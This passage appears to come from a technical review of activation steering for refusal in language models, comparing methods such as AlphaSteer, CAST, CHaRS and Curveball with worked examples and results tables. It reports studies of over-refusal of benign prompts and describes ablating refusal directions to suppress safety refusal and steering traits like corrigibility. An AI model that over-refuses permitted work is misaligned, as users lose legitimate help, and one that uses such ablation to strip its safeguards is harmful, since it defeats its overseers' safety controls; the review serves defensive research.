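Their own results support this objection. In Llama, ablating the subspaces built from responses did not suppress refusal in any of the four test conditions, including plain harmful requests with no instruction to refuse. Yet a single direction built from prompts did suppress refusal of those plain requests. The response-based method therefore missed a direction that exists, so its failure on instructed refusal is poor evidence that instructed refusal has no such direction.

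The failure of the prompt-based subspaces is more informative because it doesn't depend on the response-based method and suggests that instructed refusal can persist without the direction that controls safety refusal. The subspaces may have failed because Wang and colleagues ablated only in the middle third of the layers, so later layers could still use the instruction. Whatever the reason, a different direction could still control instructed refusal alone.

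Son and colleagues compared safety and knowledge refusals using matching contrasts. They took both directions from the last token before the response, and the two overlapped strongly, most of all between a quarter and half of the way through the network. Their common part promoted words such as "sorry" and "regret" in the output and suppressed "yes" and "sure".

Son and colleagues did not study instructed refusal, so their results can't show how many dimensions it has. A direct test would compare activations at the end of the prompt for harmless questions with and without an instruction to refuse, then ablate the resulting direction. The reverse test would build a safety direction from finished responses. If that direction also failed to control safety refusal, the cause would be the use of finished responses.

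### Enough for control and necessary for refusal

"One direction works" means that at least one direction is enough to control refusal under the conditions tested, while "refusal is multidimensional" often means that many different directions have an effect. Both claims are true in the sum example, where the model uses only one number but any direction from east to north is enough. Wang and colleagues' result for safety refusal is therefore compatible with Wollschläger and colleagues' cones. It is also compatible with the 11 category directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which have similar effects when added.

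The same example shows why successful steering can't identify the direction a model uses. Adding (8, 0) or (4, 4) raises the sum by 8, so the two vectors have identical effects on refusal. They differ by (4, −4), which the model ignores. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the general argument. For small changes, a matrix J describes how a change in the activation affects the output. If J maps some vector v₀ to zero, then

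J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and adding v₀ to a steering vector v makes no difference, to a first approximation.

Their experiments don't show that real models ignore many directions. They steered two models towards traits such as formality and politeness, but not refusal, then added a perpendicular vector of the same length to the steering vector. In Qwen2.5-3B, this addition changed the output scores 0.67 to 0.73 times as much as replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length. Replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding one does, so we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 if the model ignored no directions. The ratios in Llama-3.1-8B were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68.

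Maskey and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, it took more principal components to account for 80% of the variance in activations for over-refused prompts than in activations for refused harmful requests. But the over-refused prompts came from different tasks, and differences between tasks add variance. The number of components measures how varied the activations are, and it could be high even if one direction controlled every over-refusal.

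Several dimensions are necessary only if no single direction is enough. Suppose a model refuses whenever either coordinate is above 2, one harmful request is at (6, 0) and another is at (0, 6). Ablating the direction (1, 0) makes the model answer the first request but leaves the second at (0, 6). Ablating (1, 1) moves the requests to (3, −3) and (−3, 3), and the model still refuses both. No single direction works for both requests, but ablating the whole plane does. Yet adding the single vector (8, 0) is enough to make the model refuse a benign request at (0, 0). Refusal may therefore involve a second dimension even if adding one vector induces it, or if ablating one direction removes it for one kind of request.

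To test whether refusal needs more than one dimension, researchers would need refused requests of many kinds. They would search directly for the single direction whose ablation stops the most refusals, starting from many random vectors so that the result didn't depend on one bad search. They would then search for the best subspace of two dimensions, then three, using the same data and layers. Refusal would need more than one dimension if, even after further searching, ablating the best single direction stopped far fewer refusals of new requests than ablating the best subspace, with responses equally coherent. A useful control would ablate subspaces that account for as much variance but were not chosen for their effect on refusal.

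Winninger's results for Qwen3-8B come closest, but they don't compare the best possible single direction with the best possible subspace. Over-refusal would be a good setting for the full experiment because wrongly refused benign prompts already come from many tasks, and a successful ablation would produce ordinary translations and summaries instead of harmful text.

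## Steering that depends on the input: null spaces, clusters and curved paths

A fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount, whether the prompt is harmful or benign. Several newer methods compute the edit from the activation instead. Some try to leave benign activations unchanged, some choose among several vectors, and some follow curved paths. The best evidence on refusal comes from the first group. Researchers have tested the others mainly on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and personality, and those results may not carry over to refusal.

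### Steering outside the benign space

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the steering vector with a matrix Δ that acts on the activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ is the steering strength. The added term Δh should be zero for a benign activation and equal the refusal vector r for a harmful one.

The first requirement can be met using the null space of the benign activations, the directions in which none of them has a component. Suppose activations have three coordinates, and the third is zero for every benign activation, as in (2, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 0). The benign activations span the first two coordinates, so the null space is the third axis. Let P be the projection that keeps only the third coordinate. P maps every benign activation to (0, 0, 0), which any matrix M maps to zero. So if Δ = MP, benign prompts get no steering.

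This leaves M free to meet the second requirement. A harmful activation at (3, 1, 2) projects to (0, 0, 2), and M only has to map (0, 0, 2) to r. If r = (0, 4, 2) and λ = 1, steering moves the harmful activation to (3, 5, 4) and leaves both benign ones unchanged.

With many harmful prompts, no single matrix fits them all exactly, so Sheng and colleagues choose M by regularised least squares:

minimise ‖MPH − R‖² + α‖MP‖²

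The columns of H are harmful activations, every column of R is the same vector r, and α penalises large matrices. A formula gives the solution directly. For Llama-3.1-8B this took 90 seconds, while fine-tuning the model to refuse took 20 minutes with the same amount of data.

Because the columns of R are identical, the solution always has the form

Δh = (w·h)r

for some vector w in the null space. AlphaSteer therefore still steers along one fixed direction. Only the strength depends on the input, through a linear score w·h that should be near 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for benign ones. In the example, w = (0, 0, 0.5), so a request with a third coordinate of 1 gets half the push. A request with a third coordinate of −2 gets the full push in the wrong direction, away from refusal.

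With enough prompts, real benign activations have at least a small component in almost every direction. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 benign prompts, and activations in Llama-3.1-8B have only 4,096 dimensions. The researchers ranked the directions by how much of the benign activations they contain and treated the lowest 60% as the null space. For benign test prompts, these directions held between 0.7% and 4.1% of an activation's squared length, depending on the layer. At 4%, the component in these directions is 20% as long as the whole activation. Steering therefore still shifts activations on benign prompts, and only a test of the model's behaviour can show whether the shift is small enough.

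### Results against fixed vectors

The tests covered seven kinds of jailbreak, the safe prompts in XSTest, and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The table compares AlphaSteer with three other methods. The first adds the fixed vector r to every prompt. Surgical also uses a fixed vector, which it gets by taking a vector for false refusals and removing the overlap with warranted refusal. Conditional activation steering (CAST) adds its vector only to some prompts. For each method, the table gives the share of jailbreaks refused (averaged over the seven kinds), the share of safe XSTest prompts answered, and the share of mathematics problems solved.

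| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49%, 92%, 81% | 21%, 97%, 96% | 25%, 82%, 79% |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100%, 4%, 65% | 100%, 72%, 1% | 99%, 6%, 0% |
| Surgical | 83%, 62%, 80% | 80%, 72%, 66% | 34%, 88%, 68% |
| CAST | 83%, 90%, 0% | 67%, 94%, 0% | 73%, 76%, 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 93%, 91%, 84% | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98%, 79%, 79% |

With AlphaSteer, the models refused nearly as many jailbreaks as with the fixed refusal vector, and over-refusal rose by less than 3 points in every model. This is a much better trade-off than any fixed vector achieved here. But the comparison with Surgical may be unfair. Surgical was designed to reduce over-refusal, yet it made over-refusal much worse in Llama and Qwen, which suggests that this test used it for a purpose it wasn't designed for.

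The size of the improvement depends on the judge. The main judge, GPT-4o, tended to count any response without a clear refusal as a successful jailbreak, even if it was harmless. For one kind of jailbreak, GPT-4o rated none of unsteered Llama's responses as safe, while Llama Guard 3 rated all of them as safe. Averaged over all seven kinds, AlphaSteer raised Llama's safety score by 43 points with GPT-4o as the judge and by 28 points with Llama Guard.

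None of the seven kinds of jailbreak appeared in the training data, so AlphaSteer generalises to new attacks. The harmful questions inside the jailbreaks were less new, because the training and test questions both came partly from AdvBench. In a further test on three variants of a jailbreak that scrambles the text of a request, Llama refused at most 15% of requests at a strength of 0.4 and at least 84% at the chosen strength of 0.5. That is a very small margin, and a slightly less familiar attack might need a higher strength.

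### A switch instead of a dial

Lee, Padhi and colleagues introduced CAST in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2025). It computes the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and a condition vector, then compares the result with a threshold. If the prompt falls on the harmful side, CAST adds the full refusal vector, and otherwise it adds nothing. A benign prompt just past the threshold therefore gets the full vector. AlphaSteer instead scales the refusal vector by its score, so a benign prompt that scores 0.1 gets a tenth of it, which may have no visible effect.

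In the tests by Sheng and colleagues, none of the three models solved any mathematics problems with CAST, although they answered 76% to 94% of the safe XSTest prompts. For Llama, most mathematics problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold. The condition evidently separated harmful questions from harmless ones with alarming words, but it did not separate them from mathematics problems.

These figures come from the developers of a competing method, and they conflict with the original claim that CAST preserves a model's usefulness. A developer would also quickly notice a score of zero on all mathematics and fix it by moving the threshold or adding mathematics to the benign examples. The results for harmful compliance in *SteeringSafety* were also more favourable to conditional steering. CAST's failure on mathematics is still a useful warning that a threshold that works on one collection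 of benign prompts can fail completely on another.

### How much the benign sample has to cover

AlphaSteer has the same weakness in a milder form. If the sample contains few kinds of benign prompt, it can miss many directions that benign activations use, and the method then steers harmless prompts that have large components along those directions. With 3,000 benign prompts instead of 14,000, Llama answered 58% of the safe XSTest prompts, down from 91%. It still refused jailbreaks, so the smaller sample made AlphaSteer behave more like a fixed vector.

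The sample's content probably matters as well as its size. It included 10,000 everyday Alpaca instructions and 4,000 prompts from the over-refusal benchmark CoCoNot. A developer who used only Alpaca might see more over-refusal on XSTest.

Another setting is the share of directions treated as empty. At 10%, Llama refused 82% of jailbreaks and answered 93% of the XSTest prompts. At 99%, it refused 99% of jailbreaks, but it answered only 78% of the XSTest prompts and solved 33% of the GSM8K problems. Results were good between 30% and 60%, so this setting needs less care than the strength.

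Sheng and colleagues also tested their method on an unfamiliar subject by removing all mathematics from the benign sample. Accuracy on the mathematics problems in GSM8K changed by at most 4 points in any model. This is encouraging, but these problems are short English texts, like much of the remaining sample. The safe Swahili conversations that Feng and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged would be a harder test.

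When Sheng and colleagues replaced the linear map with a small neural network, which is more flexible, Llama refused about as many jailbreaks but answered fewer of the safe XSTest prompts, only 64%. They suspect that the network overfitted. The models they tested had 1 to 9 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model.

### Several prototypes instead of one mean

AlphaSteer varies the strength of one vector. If benign and harmful requests form clusters, or if different inputs need different changes, varying its direction might also help.

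Kayan and Zhang (2025), in *Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models*, tried this on reasoning. They ran Llama-3-8B on each training problem with and without the phrase "Let's think step by step" and subtracted one activation from the other. Instead of averaging these differences into one vector, they sorted them into k clusters and used the centre of each cluster, μⱼ, as a prototype. For a new problem with activation h, the steering vector is the sum of its projections onto the prototypes:

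v = Σⱼ (h·μⱼ / ‖μⱼ‖²) μⱼ

Each prototype contributes in proportion to how much of it the activation already contains. The method adds a multiple of v once, at the token where the model begins its answer.

On GSM8K with a plain prompt, accuracy was 68% without steering, 74% with the difference of means and 78% with prototypes. Across two mathematics benchmarks and three prompt styles, accuracy was 1 to 4 points higher with prototypes than with the single difference-of-means vector.

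The gain is consistent but may not come from having several prototypes. The prototypes were only 8° to 22° apart, so if an activation has positive components along all of them, the steering vector v must lie within 22° of each one. Its direction can therefore hardly vary, though its strength can vary much more. Projection also differs from adding a mean because it amplifies the component an activation already has along a prototype. With one prototype at (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) gets a push of (3, 0), while (−3, 4) gets a push of (−3, 0), away from step-by-step reasoning. Projecting onto the single mean would be a useful control because it would apply the same rule without the clusters.

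### Matching clusters

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, vary the direction more. Their main test concerned truthfulness, and they steered inside attention heads, the parts of an attention step that each produce their own vector. They first selected the heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. For each of these heads, the method then works as follows:

1. It sorts the activations for true answers into n clusters, and those for false answers into another n.
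2. It pairs each false cluster with a different true cluster and takes the direction from the first centre to the second. Of all possible pairings, it keeps the one whose n directions have the highest average cosine similarity to one another.
3. For a new activation, one version uses the direction that belongs to the nearest cluster. The other, called min-perp, uses the direction best aligned with the activation itself.

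Suppose the false clusters are centred at (0, 0) and (0, 4) and the true ones at (3, 0) and (3, 4). Pairing them straight across gives two difference vectors of (3, 0), with a cosine of 1. Pairing them diagonally gives (3, 4) and (3, −4), with a cosine of −0.28, so the method pairs them straight across.

The researchers tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, scoring answers on whether they were both true and informative. One of their two versions did best in four models, and SEA, which applies the same pair of projections to every input, did best in the other two. Min-perp raised scores by an average of 34% relative to no steering, compared with 17% for SEA and 16% for ITI, which also steers attention heads but uses one direction in each.

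Much of this advantage comes from Gemma-2-2B, which started with a very low score that min-perp doubled. Without that model, the average improvement is about 20% for min-perp and 21% for SEA. Min-perp also did slightly worse than ITI on Mistral 7B and Gemma-2-9B. Steering along several directions therefore helped some models a lot and others hardly at all.

More flexible versions did worse. One version could combine the false cluster and the true cluster nearest to each activation, without any fixed pairing. It scored lower than the nearest-cluster version in all six models, by an average of 0.033 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Also letting the method choose the number of true and false clusters separately lowered the score by another 0.041. The more flexible versions seem to have fitted noise in the clusters.

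Only two of the study's results concern refusal. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as true, so a model can score well on truth by declining to answer. Llama 2 7B declined 37% of the questions without steering, 31% with ITI and 8% with min-perp. Refusing these factual questions is unnecessary, so a lower rate is better, but the result doesn't show how steering affects refusal of harmful requests. In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, steering away from toxic answers raised the share of safe responses to malicious prompts from 74% to 85% with the nearest-cluster version and 79% with ITI. Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature reached 92%.

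IDEEA also needs more tuning than ITI. Both require a developer to choose the number of heads and the steering strength, but IDEEA adds the number of clusters. Wang and colleagues tried 45 combinations of settings for each version of IDEEA and 9 for ITI. They warn that steering an early head changes the activations that reach later heads, so the clusters found in the unsteered model may no longer fit them.

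### Transport between clusters

IDEEA picks one direction for each activation, while CHaRS (Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) blends several directions. CHaRS pairs clusters by optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with as little total movement as possible. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) tested how much this adds to a difference of means when steering a model away from toxic text.

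The method again sorts toxic and non-toxic activations into clusters. A transport plan then states how much of each toxic cluster goes to each non-toxic one, generally favouring nearby clusters. The displacement Dᵢ runs from the centre of toxic cluster i to the average of its destinations. Finally, each activation x moves by a weighted mixture of the displacements:

push(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) Dᵢ, with wᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ exp(−‖x − μᵢ‖² / (σ m(x)))

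Here μᵢ is the centre of toxic cluster i, pᵢ is its share of the toxic activations, and m(x) is the median squared distance from x to the centres. The weights add up to 1. The bandwidth σ controls how strongly the mixture favours nearby clusters. Among the nearer half of the clusters, distance can change the weights by a factor of up to about 2.7 when σ is 1 and 22,000 when σ is 0.1.

Makarov proves that the displacements, weighted by cluster size, average to the difference of means. Suppose toxic clusters at (0, 0) and (4, 0) hold 75% and 25% of the toxic activations, and non-toxic clusters at (0, 2) and (4, 6) hold the same shares of the non-toxic activations. The overall means are (1, 0) and (1, 3), so the difference of means is (0, 3).

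- One plan sends each toxic cluster to the non-toxic cluster above it. The displacements are (0, 2) and (0, 6), and 0.75 × (0, 2) + 0.25 × (0, 6) = (0, 3).
- Another plan spreads both toxic clusters over both destinations, so both head for (1, 3). The displacements are (1, 3) and (−3, 3), and their weighted average is again (0, 3).

Every plan must give each non-toxic cluster its full share, so the weighted average of the destinations is the non-toxic mean. The weighted average of the starting points is the toxic mean. The average shift is therefore the non-toxic mean minus the toxic mean, whatever the plan.

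A clustered method can therefore differ from steering with one vector only if its mixing weights differ from the cluster sizes. With the settings in the released CHaRS code, the weights for a typical token were within about 3% of the cluster sizes. Makarov steered one layer in Gemma-2-2B and in Granite-3.1-2B while the models continued 3,000 toxic prompts. At a strength of 2, CHaRS and the difference of means produced identical text for about half of the prompts. When Makarov steered every layer, as the CHaRS code does, the two methods were statistically equivalent in all eight tests of toxicity and fluency.

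Makarov then built a version that could differ, with 32 clusters of individual tokens and a narrow bandwidth. The table shows how much less toxicity it left than the difference of means did at the same strength:

| Method | Strength | Gemma-2-2B | Granite-3.1-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 clusters, narrow bandwidth | 1 | 4% less | 6% less |
| 32 clusters, narrow bandwidth | 2 | 16% less | 29% less |
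| 32 clusters, narrow bandwidth | 3 | 39% less | 61% less |
| Nearly constant vector from 32 clusters | 3 | 30% less | 29% less |

The differences at a strength of 1 were not statistically significant. At a strength of 3, the new version clearly beat the single vector. It also produced slightly more fluent text than a difference of means strong enough to reach the same toxicity. The advantage held under two other toxicity classifiers in Granite, but under only one of them in Gemma.

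The last row, which uses a wide bandwidth and no weighting by cluster size, makes these results harder to interpret. These settings give almost every token the same push, which is close to a single fixed vector but differs from the difference of means. This push achieved most of the improvement in Gemma and about half in Granite. As Makarov acknowledges, part of the benefit may therefore come from finding a better single vector rather than from treating tokens differently.

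The advantage also appears only with strong steering, which raises the models' perplexity on non-toxic prompts. At a strength of 3, the increase ranged from 23% to 37% across all methods. When Makarov kept the narrow bandwidth but used a plan that spread each cluster over many destinations, the text degenerated into repeated fragments.

The clusters also fit new inputs less well than the data used to build them. The average push deviated from the difference of means by 5% to 13% on the fitting data and by 17% to 22% on new prompts, because the new prompts were spread across the clusters in different proportions. Makarov did not test refusal, but Abdullaev and colleagues did in a later paper that Makarov cites. They found CHaRS only about one point more effective than ordinary addition at removing refusal.

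### Differences that means miss

Clustering helps when the difference between benign and harmful activations varies across regions of activation space. The two groups can also have the same mean and differ only in spread. If benign activations lie at −1 and 1 along some direction and harmful ones at −3 and 3, both means are zero, so the difference of means along that direction is also zero and can't distinguish the groups.

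*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) describes HiDRA, a method that can detect such differences. HiDRA multiplies the activation by a large random matrix and applies a function that shrinks negative values but leaves positive ones unchanged. If the function halves negative values, the benign activations become −0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.25, and the harmful ones become −1.5 and 3, with a mean of 0.75. The means now differ by 0.5. HiDRA adds the difference in this larger space and then reverses both operations.

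How far the steering moves an activation depends on the input. If HiDRA adds 1 after applying the function, an activation of 2 moves to 3, a shift of 1. An activation of −4 becomes −2 after the function, −1 after the addition, and −2 once HiDRA reverses the function, a shift of 2.

A method can detect a difference in spread without reproducing it. In the one-dimensional example, adding 0.5 turns the benign values −0.5 and 1 into 0 and 1.5, and reversing the function leaves these unchanged. The benign activations are now closer together than they were before the function was applied, although the harmful activations are farther apart.

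The theory also guarantees a benefit only when the groups' variances differ enough relative to their means. Harmful and benign prompts usually have clearly different means, so the guarantee may not apply to them. In tests on removing refusal, HiDRA was generally somewhat more effective than adding ordinary differences of means.

### Steering in curved coordinates

Clusters approximate a complicated shape with a few straight steps. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) follows a smooth curve instead. It uses kernel principal component analysis, which finds principal components after adding products of coordinates. For instance, points on the circle x² + y² = 1 lie on a straight line when x² and y² are the coordinates. A straight step in the new coordinates can be a curved step in the old ones.

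To steer an activation, Curveball converts it to the new coordinates and adds the difference between the two class means there. It then converts the result back, though only approximately. Finally, it adds back any part of the original activation that the new coordinates can't represent, so steering doesn't erase it.

To test whether curvature matters, Raval and colleagues placed two artificial classes on patches of a sphere and varied its radius, since a smaller sphere curves more sharply. At low curvature, straight steering and Curveball performed about equally well. At high curvature, straight steering pushed points far off the surface, while Curveball stayed about three times closer to it. Across all combinations of curvature and steering strength, Curveball came about as close to the target class as straight steering, or closer, in 73% of cases.

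The test changes the sphere's size along with its curvature. The radius fell from 100 to 0.5, but the range of steering strengths stayed the same, so a straight step of a given length became 200 times as large relative to the radius. Straight steering may therefore have failed partly because the steps were too large. Scaling the steps to the radius would separate this effect from that of curvature.

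Raval and colleagues also measured curvature in real activations, by training neural networks that compress them to a few coordinates. They divided the distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the compressed points and often got a ratio well above 1. These ratios are weak evidence of curvature, because the two distances can be in different units. If the compression shrinks everything by a factor of three, the ratio is 3 even for a flat surface.

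The results on language models were mixed. In Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball beat straight steering in seven of eight multiple-choice tests, on traits such as power-seeking and self-awareness. The largest gap was for corrigibility in Phi, where Curveball raised the probability of the target answer by 93 percentage points and straight steering raised it by 2. When the models wrote freely, Curveball did better in three tests, worse in four and equally well in one. In Llama, straight steering raised a rudeness score by 86 points out of 100, and Curveball raised it by 26. Refusal was not among the traits tested, but writing a refusal is more like free writing than like answering a multiple-choice question.

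Curveball needs more data and computation than a difference of means. Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 example conversations for each behaviour, while Arditi and colleagues got good results for refusal with 32 prompts of each kind. Curveball must also convert the activation to the new coordinates and back for every token the model writes.

### Following the days of the week

Curvature is easier to establish when a concept has a known shape. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, used the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and recorded its activations at layer 28.

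To fit the activation manifold, they reduced the activations to 64 principal components and averaged the reduced activations that shared a correct answer, which gave one point for each of the seven days of the week. They then drew a smooth curve through the points in calendar order, which formed a loop.

To steer from one day to another, they replaced the activation with each of 50 points in turn, along either the loop or the straight line between the two days. Along the loop from Monday to Thursday, the model's preferred answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along straight lines, it tended to jump between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

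The geometry of a circle explains why. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 154° apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre, where we would not expect the model to favour any particular day.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the model's answer probabilities strayed from those it produces without steering. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the probabilities strayed about 2.8 times as far with straight paths as with curved ones. The researchers also searched for activations that would make the answers change naturally from one day to another. These activations followed the loop more closely than the straight line (an R² of 0.77 against 0.42), which is good evidence that the curve affects the model's answers and isn't just a pattern in the plot. The match was weaker for ages, with an R² of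 0.47 against 0.24.

A straight path and a curved path from Monday to Thursday begin and end at the same points, so full-strength steering has the same result along either one. A curved path helps only when a researcher stops partway. This might matter for refusal when a developer wants a model to be slightly more cautious without refusing everything.

Fitting a curve for refusal would be harder than for weekdays, which provide seven groups in a known order. Harmful and benign prompts give only two groups, and two averages determine only a straight line. Borderline requests could provide the missing points if a researcher sampled many replies to each one and ordered the requests by how often the model refused. The topics would have to be similar across the range, or the curve might follow changes in topic instead of refusal.
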